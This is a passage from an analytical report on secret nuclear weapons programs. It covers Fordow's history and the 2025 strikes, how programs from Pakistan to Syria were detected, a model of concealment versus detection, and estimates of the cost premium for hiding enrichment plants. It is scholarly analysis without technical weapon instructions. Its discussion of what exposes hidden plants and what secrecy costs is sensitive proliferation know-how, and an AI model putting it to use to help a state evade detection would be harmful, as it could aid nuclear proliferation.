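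The ban lasted less than four years. After the United States left the deal, Iran resumed enriching uranium at Fordow in November 2019. It enriched to 20% starting in January 2021 and later to 60%. By mid-2025 the plant held about 2,700 centrifuges, close to its original capacity.

By then Fordow's small size mattered much less. Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium goes into the early stages, and Iran already had a stock enriched to 60%. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Fordow could turn that stock into 233 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in three weeks, enough for nine weapons. In 2009 Oelrich and Barzashka had expected the plant to take 3.4 years to make enough for one. Better centrifuges account for some of the difference, but most of it comes from starting with 60% uranium. According to the archive, Fordow's designers had intended it to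 be a small, well-protected plant for the last stage of enrichment, and it had become one. The earlier stages had taken place largely in the open at Natanz, and inspectors were still visiting both plants.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel went to war with Iran on June 13, 2025. Its aircraft badly damaged other nuclear sites, but it had no bomb that could reach Fordow's halls, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*. Only the United States had a bomb that might reach them, the GBU-57, a very large penetrating bomb that only the American B-2 bomber can deliver. Even this bomb might not have been enough. That spring, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research center, had estimated that it reaches about 60 meters and that an attacker would probably have to hit the same point several times.

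On June 22 six B-2s dropped twelve of these bombs on Fordow, according to the encyclopedia article *Fordow Uranium Enrichment Plant*. The bombs struck at two ventilation shafts. The Institute for Science and International Security judges the damage likely to be significant and says Iran would have to repair or rebuild the ventilation before it could use the plant again (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*). The IAEA said it expected "very significant damage". An American intelligence assessment found that the strikes had largely destroyed Fordow but only partly damaged Natanz and another site, Isfahan, according to an NBC report relayed in Worthy News' *U.S. Officials Confirm Fordow Nuclear Facility ‘Obliterated’*.

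These judgments all rest on satellite images, intelligence and calculation. No outside inspector has seen the halls since the attack, so it is not publicly known whether the bombs broke into them, or whether blast and shock wrecked the centrifuges without a breach. A buried plant is hard to observe even after it has been bombed, and its owner may be the only one who knows how much survived.

### Fordow in late 2026

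Fordow appears to be out of use. By November 2025 Iran had filled in the holes left by the bombs but had not cleared the soil it had packed into the tunnel entrances. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials said the country had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Fordow and Natanz. In February 2026 the IAEA reported in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* that satellite images showed activity at Fordow, but the agency could not tell what it was for.

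The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on February 28, 2026. The Jerusalem Post reported that they concentrated on sites connected with building a weapon and did little new damage to enrichment plants. In July, satellite images showed no restoration work at Fordow, according to the paper's article *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*.

Iran has still not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of November 13, 2026, which deals mainly with another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared that plant the day before the 2025 war began. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing started that morning. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is, whether it holds nuclear material or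 what condition it is in. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where the IAEA thinks Iran keeps a significant part of its most highly enriched uranium.

### What the strikes showed about depth

Fordow was built under 80 meters of rock, too deep for Israel to destroy without American help. The United States used a dozen of its largest penetrating bombs on the plant, compared with two on the much bigger but shallower halls at Natanz. These numbers somewhat overstate the effect of depth, because Israel had already bombed Natanz repeatedly. Still, Fordow's depth meant that an American president had to approve an operation that a regional enemy could otherwise have carried out alone.

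Burying Fordow did not keep it running. Before the strikes, Albright told CNN that an attacker would not need to bring down the ceilings, because wrecking the tunnels and the electricity supply would stop work for months. The Americans aimed at the ventilation, and 17 months later there was still no public sign that the plant was operating. An enrichment plant needs air, power and a way in, however deep it is. Stored uranium needs much less, which may be why the material that most worries the IAEA is probably still in tunnels at Isfahan. Before the American attack, Nephew (2025) warned in *The United States May Destroy the Fordow Enrichment Plant* that eliminating Fordow was necessary but would not be sufficient.

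Construction at Pickaxe Mountain, another underground Iranian site, was heavier in 2026 than at any earlier point in the site's history, according to Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reported that the Pentagon has hurried to test weapons that may penetrate deeper than the bombs it used on Fordow. Iran does not let inspectors into Pickaxe Mountain and may be hiding its real purpose. But commercial satellites photograph it regularly, so Iran cannot be hiding that it exists, and the extra digging must mainly be for protection.

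## How long secrecy lasted and what it bought

Iran hid Fordow for two to seven years, depending on when the work began, and the CIA was watching the mountain from 2006. Other secret programs also lost their secrecy in stages. A foreign government first suspected something, then worked out what it was, and finally the public found out. The table separates these stages and adds South Africa's and Pakistan's programs, which both produced weapons.

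| Program | Start | First foreign suspicion | Firm identification | Public exposure | What settled it | Progress when identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, separation plant | About 1958 | December 1960 | Unclear; weapons by 1969 | 1986 | A former worker | Already had weapons |
| Pakistan, centrifuges | 1970s | 1977 | 1978–1979 | April 1979 | Orders for equipment | Plant still lacked main components |
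| South Africa, weapons | Mid-1970s | By 1976 | August 1977, from a test site | 1993 | Satellites, then its own disclosure | Preparing a test site |
| Iraq, calutrons | 1981 | December 1990 | June 1991 | July 1991 | A defector and inspectors' photographs | A few grams of highly enriched uranium |
| Libya, centrifuges | Early 1980s | Unclear | By October 2003 | December 2003 | Suppliers and a seized shipment | No enriched uranium |
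| Syria, reactor | About 2001 | 2001–2003 | Spring 2007 | September 2007 to April 2008 | Photographs from inside | Reactor nearly finished |
| Iran, Kalaye and Natanz | 1985 | Unclear | By 2002 | August 2002 | An exile group, then particle samples | Uranium enriched to 1.2% |
| Iran, Fordow | 2002–2007 | 2006 | 2009 | September 2009 | Secret intelligence | No centrifuges installed |

The dates of first suspicion are the least reliable because they depend on what governments have released, and governments may have had suspicions earlier than the table shows. Burr (2019), in *Maintain Impediments*, dates the discovery of Pakistan's enrichment program to 1979 but says it is unclear how and when President Jimmy Carter's administration learned of it. According to Dawn, a 1978 American report that might have clarified this is missing, and Burr fears that someone destroyed it.

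From the first work to firm identification, secrecy lasted about six years in Syria, ten in Iraq, 17 in Iran and 20 or more in Libya. Most of those years in Iraq, Iran and Libya went into research and small-scale tests, and the large plants stayed secret for less time. Iraq signed the contract for Tarmiya in 1987, four years before inspectors understood what it was. Libya's main centrifuge order stayed secret for about three years, until the seizure of the *BBC China*, and Iran's Natanz plant for less than two years after construction began. Syria's reactor stayed secret longer than any of these. Israel's separation plant is the main exception, and the declared reactor on the same site helped conceal it.

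Governments also kept quiet about what they had found. Israel said nothing in public about Syria's reactor for months after identifying it, and Britain and the United States hid the seizure of Libya's centrifuge parts for about ten weeks. A state with a secret plant therefore can't infer from public silence that the plant is still undetected.

### Which sources mattered most

People and stolen documents did more than any sensor to identify these plants. Iraq's defector, Israel's former worker and the Tinners, who supplied Libya, all had inside knowledge. The photographs of Syria's reactor came from an official's computer. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, told MIT News that the "most powerful insights" into Iran's program came from traditional intelligence rather than IAEA inspections. The National Academies expected human sources to be much more useful for detecting a production plant,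 which has hundreds of workers, than for detecting a hidden stock of finished material, which a few people can look after.

Suppliers exposed programs that bought their equipment abroad, such as Libya's and Pakistan's. South Africa developed its own enrichment process, so the CIA had no foreign seller of the technology to recruit.

Satellites were most useful for showing analysts where to look and confirming what somebody had told them. They photographed Al Kibar, Tarmiya and the mountain at Fordow, but the images didn't show what was inside. They did better in South Africa, where the first firm evidence was a nuclear test site in open desert.

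Environmental samples helped most once inspectors knew where to look. They contradicted Iran's account of Kalaye Electric and Syria's account of Al Kibar, but neither site was a secret by then. Long-range sampling might help find unknown sites. In 1999 an IAEA expert group estimated that, in stable weather, a detector more than 100 kilometers downwind could pick up krypton-85 from a small plutonium separation plant. Centrifuge plants can release far less material. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, a review article, found that nobody had deployed a robust long-range system, because of cost, technical limits, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about what there would be to detect.

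This ranking probably favors human sources somewhat, because defectors can tell their stories to newspapers, while agencies rarely admit which phone calls they intercepted.

### South Africa

South Africa enriched uranium openly but hid how its process worked and what the uranium was for. It announced the new process in 1970, and in 1975 its prime minister said that a pilot plant at Valindaba was running. Declassified records collected in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) show that American analysts were still unsure of the details five years after the announcement. In September 1976 the CIA noted another rumor of weapons work but found no convincing evidence for it.

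On August 6, 1977, President Carter received a message from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. A Soviet satellite had spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and Brezhnev asked for "energetic efforts" to stop South Africa, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). An American satellite confirmed the finding. Under international pressure, South Africa canceled the test and dismantled the site, and that November the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo. Armscor, the state arms company, then took over the weapons program and continued it, according to the Nuclear Museum.

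American intelligence agencies had predicted this twelve days after Brezhnev's message, when they judged that South Africa might put off a test but would probably not give up the bomb. They knew much less about South Africa's progress. *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*, a memorandum written about eight months after the discovery, described them as "still far from certain what the South Africans are up to".

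In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion. The Los Angeles Times reported in *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since ‘70s Told* (1990) that, according to CIA documents released that year, South Africa had almost certainly tested a bomb. A presidential panel thought it more likely that something had struck the satellite, and the question is still open.

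In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The government gave the IAEA its production records, a list of everyone involved and access to any relevant site. Inspectors concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the enrichment plant could have made to within just under 25 kilograms. That margin is about one "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb, so even with full cooperation, accounting alone could not rule out a hidden stock of that size. No evidence of such a stock has appeared since.

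South Africa's secrecy was only partial. The United States and the Soviet Union had strong evidence of a weapons program from 1977, but in the 1980s American officials did not know how far it had progressed. That uncertainty probably helped South Africa, because a government that cannot tell whether a bomb is months or years away will struggle to justify drastic action.

### Pakistan

Pakistan's enrichment program became public while it was still buying parts, but Pakistan still got the bomb. British officials learned in 1977 that Pakistan had bought electrical inverters from the American company Emerson Electric and wanted more. A British government file, *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023), shows that the New York Times had reported much of this by the end of April 1979. The newspaper also said that a Dutch engineer had passed on information about the program at an IAEA conference.

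Britain protested diplomatically about the inverters in November 1978, but a Wilson Center publication says this was probably "too little, too late". A month later the CIA warned that the best efforts to stop Pakistan had not been enough and that Pakistan might still get the main parts it lacked. Secrecy had given Pakistan time to place many of its orders before the suppliers' governments reacted.

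The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and American priorities changed. In July 1982 President Ronald Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, with "incontrovertible intelligence" about the nuclear program. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, the meeting was secret and publicity might have endangered American aid to Pakistan, a partner in the war against Soviet forces. By then, secrecy suited Washington as well. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, 19 years after the press exposed the program.

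In five of the table's eight rows, work continued after a foreign government had strong evidence of it. Iran, for example, went on to expand Natanz and finish Fordow. The program ended around the time of discovery only in Iraq, Libya and Syria, and Iraq is a doubtful example because bombing stopped the calutrons five months before anyone firmly identified them. Discovery gives other governments the chance to act. Their response depends on whether they have the means and whether they want something else from the state more.

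### How often hiding worked

Of the ten states that Narang counts as having tried to develop a bomb in secret, only South Africa succeeded, according to Switzer's review. Of the other nine states that got the bomb, six were sprinters and three had a protector. "Most get caught along the way," Narang told MIT News, though he also thinks hiders are getting smarter. He suggests that some leaders accept the odds because they expect that, if caught, they would lose the program but stay in power.

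One success in ten cases is a small basis for a forecast. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, by the usual statistical test.

The count also depends on how Narang sorts the cases. His ten hiders include Pakistan from 1972 to 1979, but he classes it as sheltered after that, so the same program counts as both a failed hider and a successful sheltered state. He also classes Israel as sheltered, although it hid its separation plant better than anyone else and built weapons. This sorting makes sense for a theory of strategy but is misleading as a measure of secrecy, because a state that others discover and then tolerate counts as sheltered, and the remaining hiders are largely those that nobody was willing to tolerate.

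Some secret programs failed for reasons other than discovery. Libya's suppliers never delivered the centrifuge rotors, and Iraq's calutrons produced a small fraction of what their designers had planned. Both programs might have failed even if they had stayed secret for several more years.

### The programs missing from the record

Programs that nobody ever found are missing from all these counts. A state could have built a pilot plant, lost interest and dismantled it without historians ever knowing. Undiscovered arsenals are probably rarer than undiscovered early-stage programs, since a bomb deters an enemy only if the enemy suspects it exists. Including the missing cases would therefore raise the success rate for hiding more than the success rate for getting a bomb.

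Parts of known programs can also stay hidden, as Syria's uranium did for years after the raid on its reactor. The table probably understates the average period of secrecy, because it omits plants that are still secret and so have no discovery date.

Failed programs are also easier to study. Inspectors obtained Iraq's documents, Libya shipped its equipment to the United States, and Israeli agents took part of Iran's archive. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still have their weapons, and most of their records remain secret. Historians therefore know a great deal about broken machines and missing parts in failed programs, but little about any similar waste in successful ones.

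There is also a bias in the other direction. Shaw points out that Narang studied only states that had seriously considered the bomb, so his theory cannot explain why most countries never did. If some of them held back from seeking the bomb because they expected to be caught, that is a success for detection that lists of discoveries don't include.

### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, try to model how the contest might develop over ten years. They worry that AI, 3D printing and similar technologies will help states hide weapons programs faster than satellites, sensors and data analysis help others find them. They give each side an index and subtract one from the other:

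**hider's advantage = concealment index − detection index**

Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20. Concealment then rises along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, while detection goes up by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. A formula turns the gap into a chance of detection:

**chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × hider's advantage))**

The chance of detection is close to 100% while detection is well ahead, 55% when the two are level, and close to 10% once concealment is well ahead. The model's assumed rate of secret attempts is 0.05 a year worldwide, or one every 20 years. The expected number of undetected attempts is this rate times the chance of escaping detection, added up over the decade.

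The table shows results for three speeds of concealment technology. The crossover years follow from the model's equations. The larger detection effort adds 12 points in year 1 and 10 points in years 3 and 6. In the last column, states become up to four times as likely to try once hiding looks easy.

| Initial doubling time of concealment technology | Year it overtakes detection | Undetected attempts in ten years | With larger detection effort | With bolder states, usual detection |
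|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 25 months | 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 7 months | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 |

An expected 0.40 undetected attempts means a 33% chance of at least one, and 1.44 means a 76% chance. With both bolder states and the larger detection effort, the fastest case gives 0.90. Allison and Herzog conclude that investing in detection can contain the risk if concealment technology grows at a moderate pace. If it grows very fast, they think governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

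These numbers come almost entirely from assumptions. The formula switches so sharply from near-certain detection to near-certain escape that the third column is roughly 0.045 times the number of years left after the crossover. For the slowest case, that is 0.045 × 3.7, or 0.17. The crossover date depends on assumed starting values and growth rates. The paper describes the index as a way to organize thinking, not a forecast.

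The pessimistic result for the fastest case follows from the limit the model puts on detection. Even the larger effort raises detection only to 82, while concealment approaches 120, so concealment must end up ahead if it grows fast enough. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that AI might greatly improve surveillance too, but detection doesn't grow at AI's pace in any of their scenarios. The seven-month doubling time comes from measurements of what AI systems can do. Applying it to concealment assumes that the ability to hide a plant, which still needs uranium, buildings and staff, would grow as quickly.

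The rate of 0.05 attempts a year looks better grounded, but it also has problems. One argument for it starts with four programs discovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, and excludes Iraq and North Korea because they began before 1991. The remaining two discoveries in 34 years give a rate of about 0.06. But Iran's program also began before 1991, and excluding it would lower the rate to 0.03. The list also omits Libya, which restarted its purchases in 1995. The biggest problem is that the argument estimates attempts from discoveries, so it misses every program that stayed hidden, which the model is meant to count.

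Allison and Herzog also cite as support the IAEA's goal of a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. That goal concerns material inspectors already count. IAEA inspectors were not the first to find any of the eight programs in the table at the start of this section.

In one test of its assumptions, the article says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but its formula gives a reduction of only about 6%. A later test, in which a much larger change moves the risk by about a quarter, is consistent with the formula.

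The model also treats each attempt as either detected or not, ignoring how long detection takes and what happens afterward. In the historical cases, a program could be under suspicion for years, and a government that had identified one might still let it finish. The article's best-supported claim is historical and doesn't depend on the equations. It is that detection has tended to improve in jumps after a failure, as when the IAEA's members adopted the Additional Protocol six years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's calutrons.

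## Estimating the extra cost of concealment

No state has built the same nuclear plant both openly and in secret, so researchers can only estimate the extra cost of concealment. One method compares a hidden plant's cost with the likely cost of an open plant of similar output. This tends to overestimate the extra cost, because the difference also includes other causes of expense, such as inexperience and bad management. Another method adds up the expenses that only secrecy can explain, such as false walls and middlemen's fees, but the total tends to be too low because some costs of secrecy are never billed as separate expenses.

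Besides paying more, a state that hides a program may build a smaller plant, finish later, or lose everything if an enemy finds out.

### Tarmiya and the open alternatives

Tarmiya, Iraq's main calutron plant, suits the first method because experts have estimated both its cost and its capacity. By Davis and Kay's figures, $2 billion to $3 billion would have bought the capacity to make 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. That is $67 million to $200 million per kilogram of yearly capacity.

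*Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, estimates the cost of plants built openly, in 1992 dollars. The table compares these estimates with Tarmiya. Its second row uses the lower figures that emerged later: $165 million for buildings and power, 90 calutrons at $1 million to $5 million each, and Iraq's own plan for 12.7 kilograms a year. The last column uses the IAEA's significant quantity so that plutonium can be compared with uranium.

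| Plant | Cost | Yearly output | Cost per kilogram of yearly capacity | Cost per significant quantity of yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Davis and Kay | $2–3 billion | 15–30 kg uranium | $67–200 million | $1.7–5 billion |
| Tarmiya, later figures | $255–615 million | 12.7 kg uranium | $20–48 million | $0.5–1.2 billion |
| Open calutron plant | At least $200 million | 15 kg uranium | At least $13 million | At least $330 million |
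| Open centrifuge plant, without research costs | $100–500 million | 300 kg uranium | $0.3–1.7 million | $8–42 million |
| Open plutonium program, from mine to first weapon | $120–300 million | About 10 kg plutonium | $12–30 million | $96–240 million |

By Davis and Kay's figures, Tarmiya cost 40 to 600 times as much per kilogram as the centrifuge plant. That ratio is far too high an estimate of the extra cost of concealment, because Iraq could not have bought a centrifuge plant openly for a weapons program either. The centrifuge plant in the table is also 10 to 20 times larger than Tarmiya, and larger plants usually cost less per unit.

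Comparing Tarmiya with another calutron plant keeps the enrichment method the same and gives a ratio of 5 to 15 on Davis and Kay's figures, but only about 1.5 to 3.6 on the later ones. Secrecy probably explains only part of even the lower ratio, because the benchmark is a minimum that a country building its first calutron plant would probably have exceeded even without secrecy.

The plutonium program is arguably closest to the choice Iraq faced, since Iraq turned from reactors to enrichment after Israel bombed Osirak. The Office of Technology Assessment said that a country working openly could probably build a small reactor and separation plant more cheaply than it could produce enrichment equipment. On the later figures, Tarmiya cost about 2 to 13 times as much per significant quantity as the plutonium program. But the office called its plutonium estimate unrealistically low, because hardly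 any country would start such a program openly.

According to the same study, a full-scale program, especially a secret one without outside expertise, can cost 10 to 50 times as much as a minimal one, and Iraq spent over 20 times the minimum. The minimal program aims at only one or two bombs and works largely in the open or with foreign help, so these ratios combine the effects of size, inexperience and secrecy and can't be used as estimates of the extra cost of concealment alone. Iraq was also paying for several enrichment methods at once and preparing for a larger arsenal. If its enrichment work cost only $1 billion, Albright's lower limit, its ratio to the minimal program falls to between 3 and 8.

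### Counting only what secrecy explains

The second method gives much smaller numbers. In Iraq's case, the largest items are disguising Tarmiya, at most about $20 million, and building the duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat. If the duplicate's buildings were 85% finished and would have cost as much as Tarmiya's when complete, Iraq had spent about $140 million on them. Without these two items, Iraq would have paid roughly $235 million to $595 million instead of $395 million to $755 million, so the premium is about 1.3 to 1.7. This estimate leaves out the cost of making equipment at home to avoid foreign attention, but it counts the whole duplicate plant as a cost of secrecy, although Iraq also expected that plant to increase production.

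Nobody has published the cost of Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, but the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a simple 30-megawatt reactor, about the same size, would cost $35 million to $100 million. If the false walls, roof and earth bank cost $5 million, which seems high, they added 5 to 14%. At Dimona, the identifiable costs of concealment came to a few percent. In Libya's purchases, the only commission that can be compared with the value of the goods was about 3% of that value, though other middlemen took money too.

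Disguising a plant that a state would have built anyway therefore seems to add little to its cost. Secrecy becomes expensive when it forces a state to use a worse method or, as in Libya, helps keep it from getting a working plant at all.

### How much capacity a hidden plant gives up

Iran planned to install 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz and about 6% as many at Fordow. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, some estimates put the full Natanz plant's potential output at 500 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, or 20 significant quantities. Six percent of that is 30 kilograms, a little more than one significant quantity.

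The 6% figure compares a plant that Iran finished with one it did not. In August 2013 Iran was feeding uranium into only 53 of the 89 complete cascades at Natanz. Fordow was designed to hold about 19% as many machines as Iran had installed at Natanz by then, and about a third as many as were in use there.

A smaller plant also costs less, so lost output does not in itself raise the cost per unit. The loss comes from giving up economies of scale. Engineers often assume that the cost of a plant rises with the 0.6 power of its capacity. The cost per unit then changes as follows:

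**small plant's unit cost ÷ large plant's unit cost = (large capacity ÷ small capacity)^0.4**

By this rule, each unit of capacity at Fordow would cost 3.1 times as much as at a 50,000-machine Natanz, or 1.9 times as much as at the Natanz of 2013. The rule probably exaggerates the difference, because a centrifuge plant consists of many identical machines and a plant with twice the capacity needs about twice as many.

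But small plants cost more per unit of capacity than large ones even when they aren't secret. The centrifuge plant in the table would do about 54,000 separative work units a year and cost $1,900 to $9,300 per unit of yearly capacity. A commercial plant planned in Ohio was expected to cost $2.3 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Usec revises costs, capacity and schedule for enrichment plant* (2007). Commercial plants do millions of units a year. If this one did three million, it would cost about $770 per unit of yearly capacity.

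Whether this difference counts as a cost of concealment depends on what the state wants. A state that wants a large arsenal, or fuel for power stations, gives up a great deal by limiting itself to a small hidden plant, but one that wants one or two bombs a year gives up almost nothing, because it doesn't need a large plant. Fordow is probably closer to the second case, since Iran seems to have designed it for the last stage of enrichment, using uranium from elsewhere.

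### How to count lost time

Delay can raise the premium even if total spending stays the same. Suppose a government wants as much weapons material as possible within ten years. An open plant would start producing after five years and a hidden one after seven, at the same total cost and yearly output. The hidden plant would produce for three of the ten years instead of five, so each kilogram would cost 1.67 times as much as one from the open plant. Over 30 years, the same delay would add only about 9% to the cost per kilogram.

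In *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006) used project-management software to study the timetable of a weapons program. They divided the work into tasks, from refining uranium ore to final assembly, and recorded which tasks had to wait for others. For each task they estimated the time, labor, energy and money needed at a normal pace and at a faster one. They then calculated the earliest possible completion date at two levels of resources. The main economic result is that a state can finish sooner by choosing a faster but more expensive technology or by putting more resources into the critical tasks. A state that obtained stolen highly enriched uranium could skip some tasks.

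A task is critical if delaying it delays the whole project. For example, suppose a plant's building takes three years, its machines take five, and work on both starts together. If secrecy adds a year to the machines, the plant opens a year late, but the building could take an extra year without delaying the opening. Israel's separation plant could similarly absorb some delay, because it had little used fuel to process until the reactor had run for a while.

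Harney (2007) said in a talk about the model, *Anatomy of a Project to Produce Nuclear Weapons*, that the analysis assumed a covert program using centrifuges. The difference between the model's two completion dates therefore measures how much time extra resources save in a secret program. Measuring the cost of secrecy would require running the model again for an open program that could use foreign suppliers and recruit freely.

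The United States provides the best example of how fast an open team can work. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a Union Carbide team of at most 15 people learned to make centrifuges in about 1960 and had a cascade running at 80% efficiency within 15 months. Iran took 14 years just to test its first centrifuge with uranium. Most of this difference came from advantages unrelated to secrecy. The Americans were following a design that Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist, had helped to develop in the Soviet Union and then reproduced in Virginia, and they could draw on American industry.

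### Other reasons for slow programs

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thinks the main cause of delay is bad management. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he argues that leaders in states with weak institutions interfere with their scientists and undermine the professional standards a weapons project depends on. By his count, successful projects that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, and later ones about 17.

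If Hymans is right, an open program would have lost most of those ten extra years too. But the averages alone are not enough to show this. The later projects also faced the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tighter export controls, and more of them were secret, all of which could have slowed them down.

Individual programs provide better evidence. Braut-Hegghammer blames Libya's failure on a state too weak to run the program, and much of Iraq's trouble on how Saddam Hussein governed. Saddam let rival organizations compete and had few reliable ways to check what scientists told him. Scott Kemp partly supports this view in *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview. After studying the history of 21 centrifuge programs, he concluded that the hard part today is knowing how to run a research program. He named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions.

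Iran's declared plant also performed badly. In 2009 Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists calculated that its centrifuges were performing at 20 to 25% of the level one might expect, though Albright and Brannan put the figure higher. Secrecy cannot have been the reason, since inspectors visited the plant regularly. If a hidden plant fell equally short, comparing it with a well-run plant elsewhere would make concealment appear to multiply the cost by four or five.

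Secrecy can make bad management worse, however, as it probably did when Iraqi scientists wrote misleading reports about the calutrons. Because the two causes overlap, subtracting the cost of bad management from the total does not give the cost of secrecy.

Sanctions, export controls and sabotage also raise costs for open programs, sometimes more than for hidden ones, because a government has to know about a program before it can sanction or sabotage it. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, whose location was publicly known. A state avoids some of these costs while its plant stays secret, so a full estimate of the premium should subtract them.

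### The case that hiding is cheap

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. If he is right, almost any state could now use centrifuges, the method that is both cheap and hard to detect, without the foreign suppliers who exposed Libya's and Pakistan's programs.

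*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant able to make enough uranium for one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. If a bomb takes 25 kilograms, that is $0.8 million per kilogram of yearly capacity, within the range for the much larger centrifuge plant in the table. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a country that already knew how to make and run centrifuges might add 30 kilograms of yearly capacity for only $2 million to $5 million, though building and running the plant in secret might cost substantially more.

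The premium for secrecy hardly matters when a plant is cheap. If secrecy tripled the cost of a $20 million plant, it would add $40 million, which almost any government could afford. Raising the cost of a $1 billion plant by only 30% would add $300 million. The ratio of secret to open cost is useful for comparing methods of concealment, but a government deciding whether it can afford to hide a plant will care more about the total.

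However, the $20 million figure doesn't include the cost of learning to build a plant. Libya spent at least $100 million without enriching any uranium, and Iraq's centrifuge group made rapid progress only after German engineers arrived. Kemp's evidence that states can develop centrifuges independently includes countries such as Italy and Sweden, which never built weapons. Their experience shows that the technology is accessible, but not whether a state could keep a weapons program secret from people who were looking for it. Workers and documents have exposed more plants than long-range detectors have, and they can expose a small plant too.

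Kemp's argument is therefore most convincing for a country with good engineers and an existing nuclear industry, where the premium on a small centrifuge plant is probably close to 1.

### Adding the risk of discovery

The premium so far assumes that the hidden plant survives to produce something. Suppose the plant costs P times as much per unit of output as an open one, and the state loses it before it produces anything with probability p. The state pays the full cost either way but gets output only with probability 1 − p. Dividing the cost by the expected output gives:

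**expected premium = P ÷ (1 − p)**

If P is 3 and p is one half, the expected premium is 6. The table shows other values.

| Premium if the plant survives (P) | 25% chance of loss | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 11 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| 10 | 13 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

A cheaply hidden plant with a 75% chance of loss is a slightly worse bargain than one that costs three times as much as an open plant but has only a 25% chance of loss. More generally, extra secrecy is worth buying if it raises the cost per unit by a smaller factor than it raises the chance of survival. Cutting the chance of loss from 75% to 50% doubles the chance of survival, so it justifies paying up to twice as much per unit. A government may therefore have good reason to pay a high premium for secrecy.

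The formula depends on several assumptions, and changing them can make a large difference. In each of these examples, P is 3 and p is one half:

- The state has spent all the money before it loses the plant. If discovery comes when it has spent only half, the expected premium falls from 6 to 4.5.
- The plant has produced nothing before the loss. If it has already made half its planned output, and the state keeps the material, the figure is 4.
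- An open plant is safe. If an enemy is just as likely to destroy an open plant before it produces anything, the risk cancels out and the premium is 3 again.

After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq could hardly have assumed that a declared reactor was safe. Natanz was also a declared plant, but Iran had been enriching uranium there for 18 years before Israel and the United States bombed it.

The formula also includes only the cost of the plant, not the cost of any sanctions or war that might follow discovery. It assumes that a government cares about average cost over many attempts, but a ruler who needs one bomb and can try only once will care more about the chance of failure.

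The historical evidence for p is poor. Of the eight programs compared earlier, three ended around the time of discovery, which suggests a value of about 0.4. Narang's count, in which nine of ten hiders failed, suggests 0.9. With P at 3, the expected premium is about 5 if p is 0.4 and 30 if p is 0.9. That range is much wider than the uncertainty about the cost of disguising a building. Both estimates of p could be too high, because some programs failed for other reasons and neither count includes programs that nobody found.

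### Ranges for each cost

The ranges below draw on all the cases. The percentages are rough judgments of the chance that the true figure falls within each range.

| Cost of concealment | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising a plant, with the same method and size | 1 to 1.2 times the open cost | 75% |
| Hiding a small centrifuge plant, for a state that already knows how to build one | 1 to 2 times | 60% |
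| Iraq's calutron program, compared with an open program it could have run | 1.3 to 13 times | 70% |
| Lost economies of scale, for a state that wanted a large plant | 1.5 to 3 times | 50% |
| Delay due to secrecy alone | 0 to 5 years | 50% |
| Chance of losing the plant before it produces anything useful | 40 to 90% | 50% |

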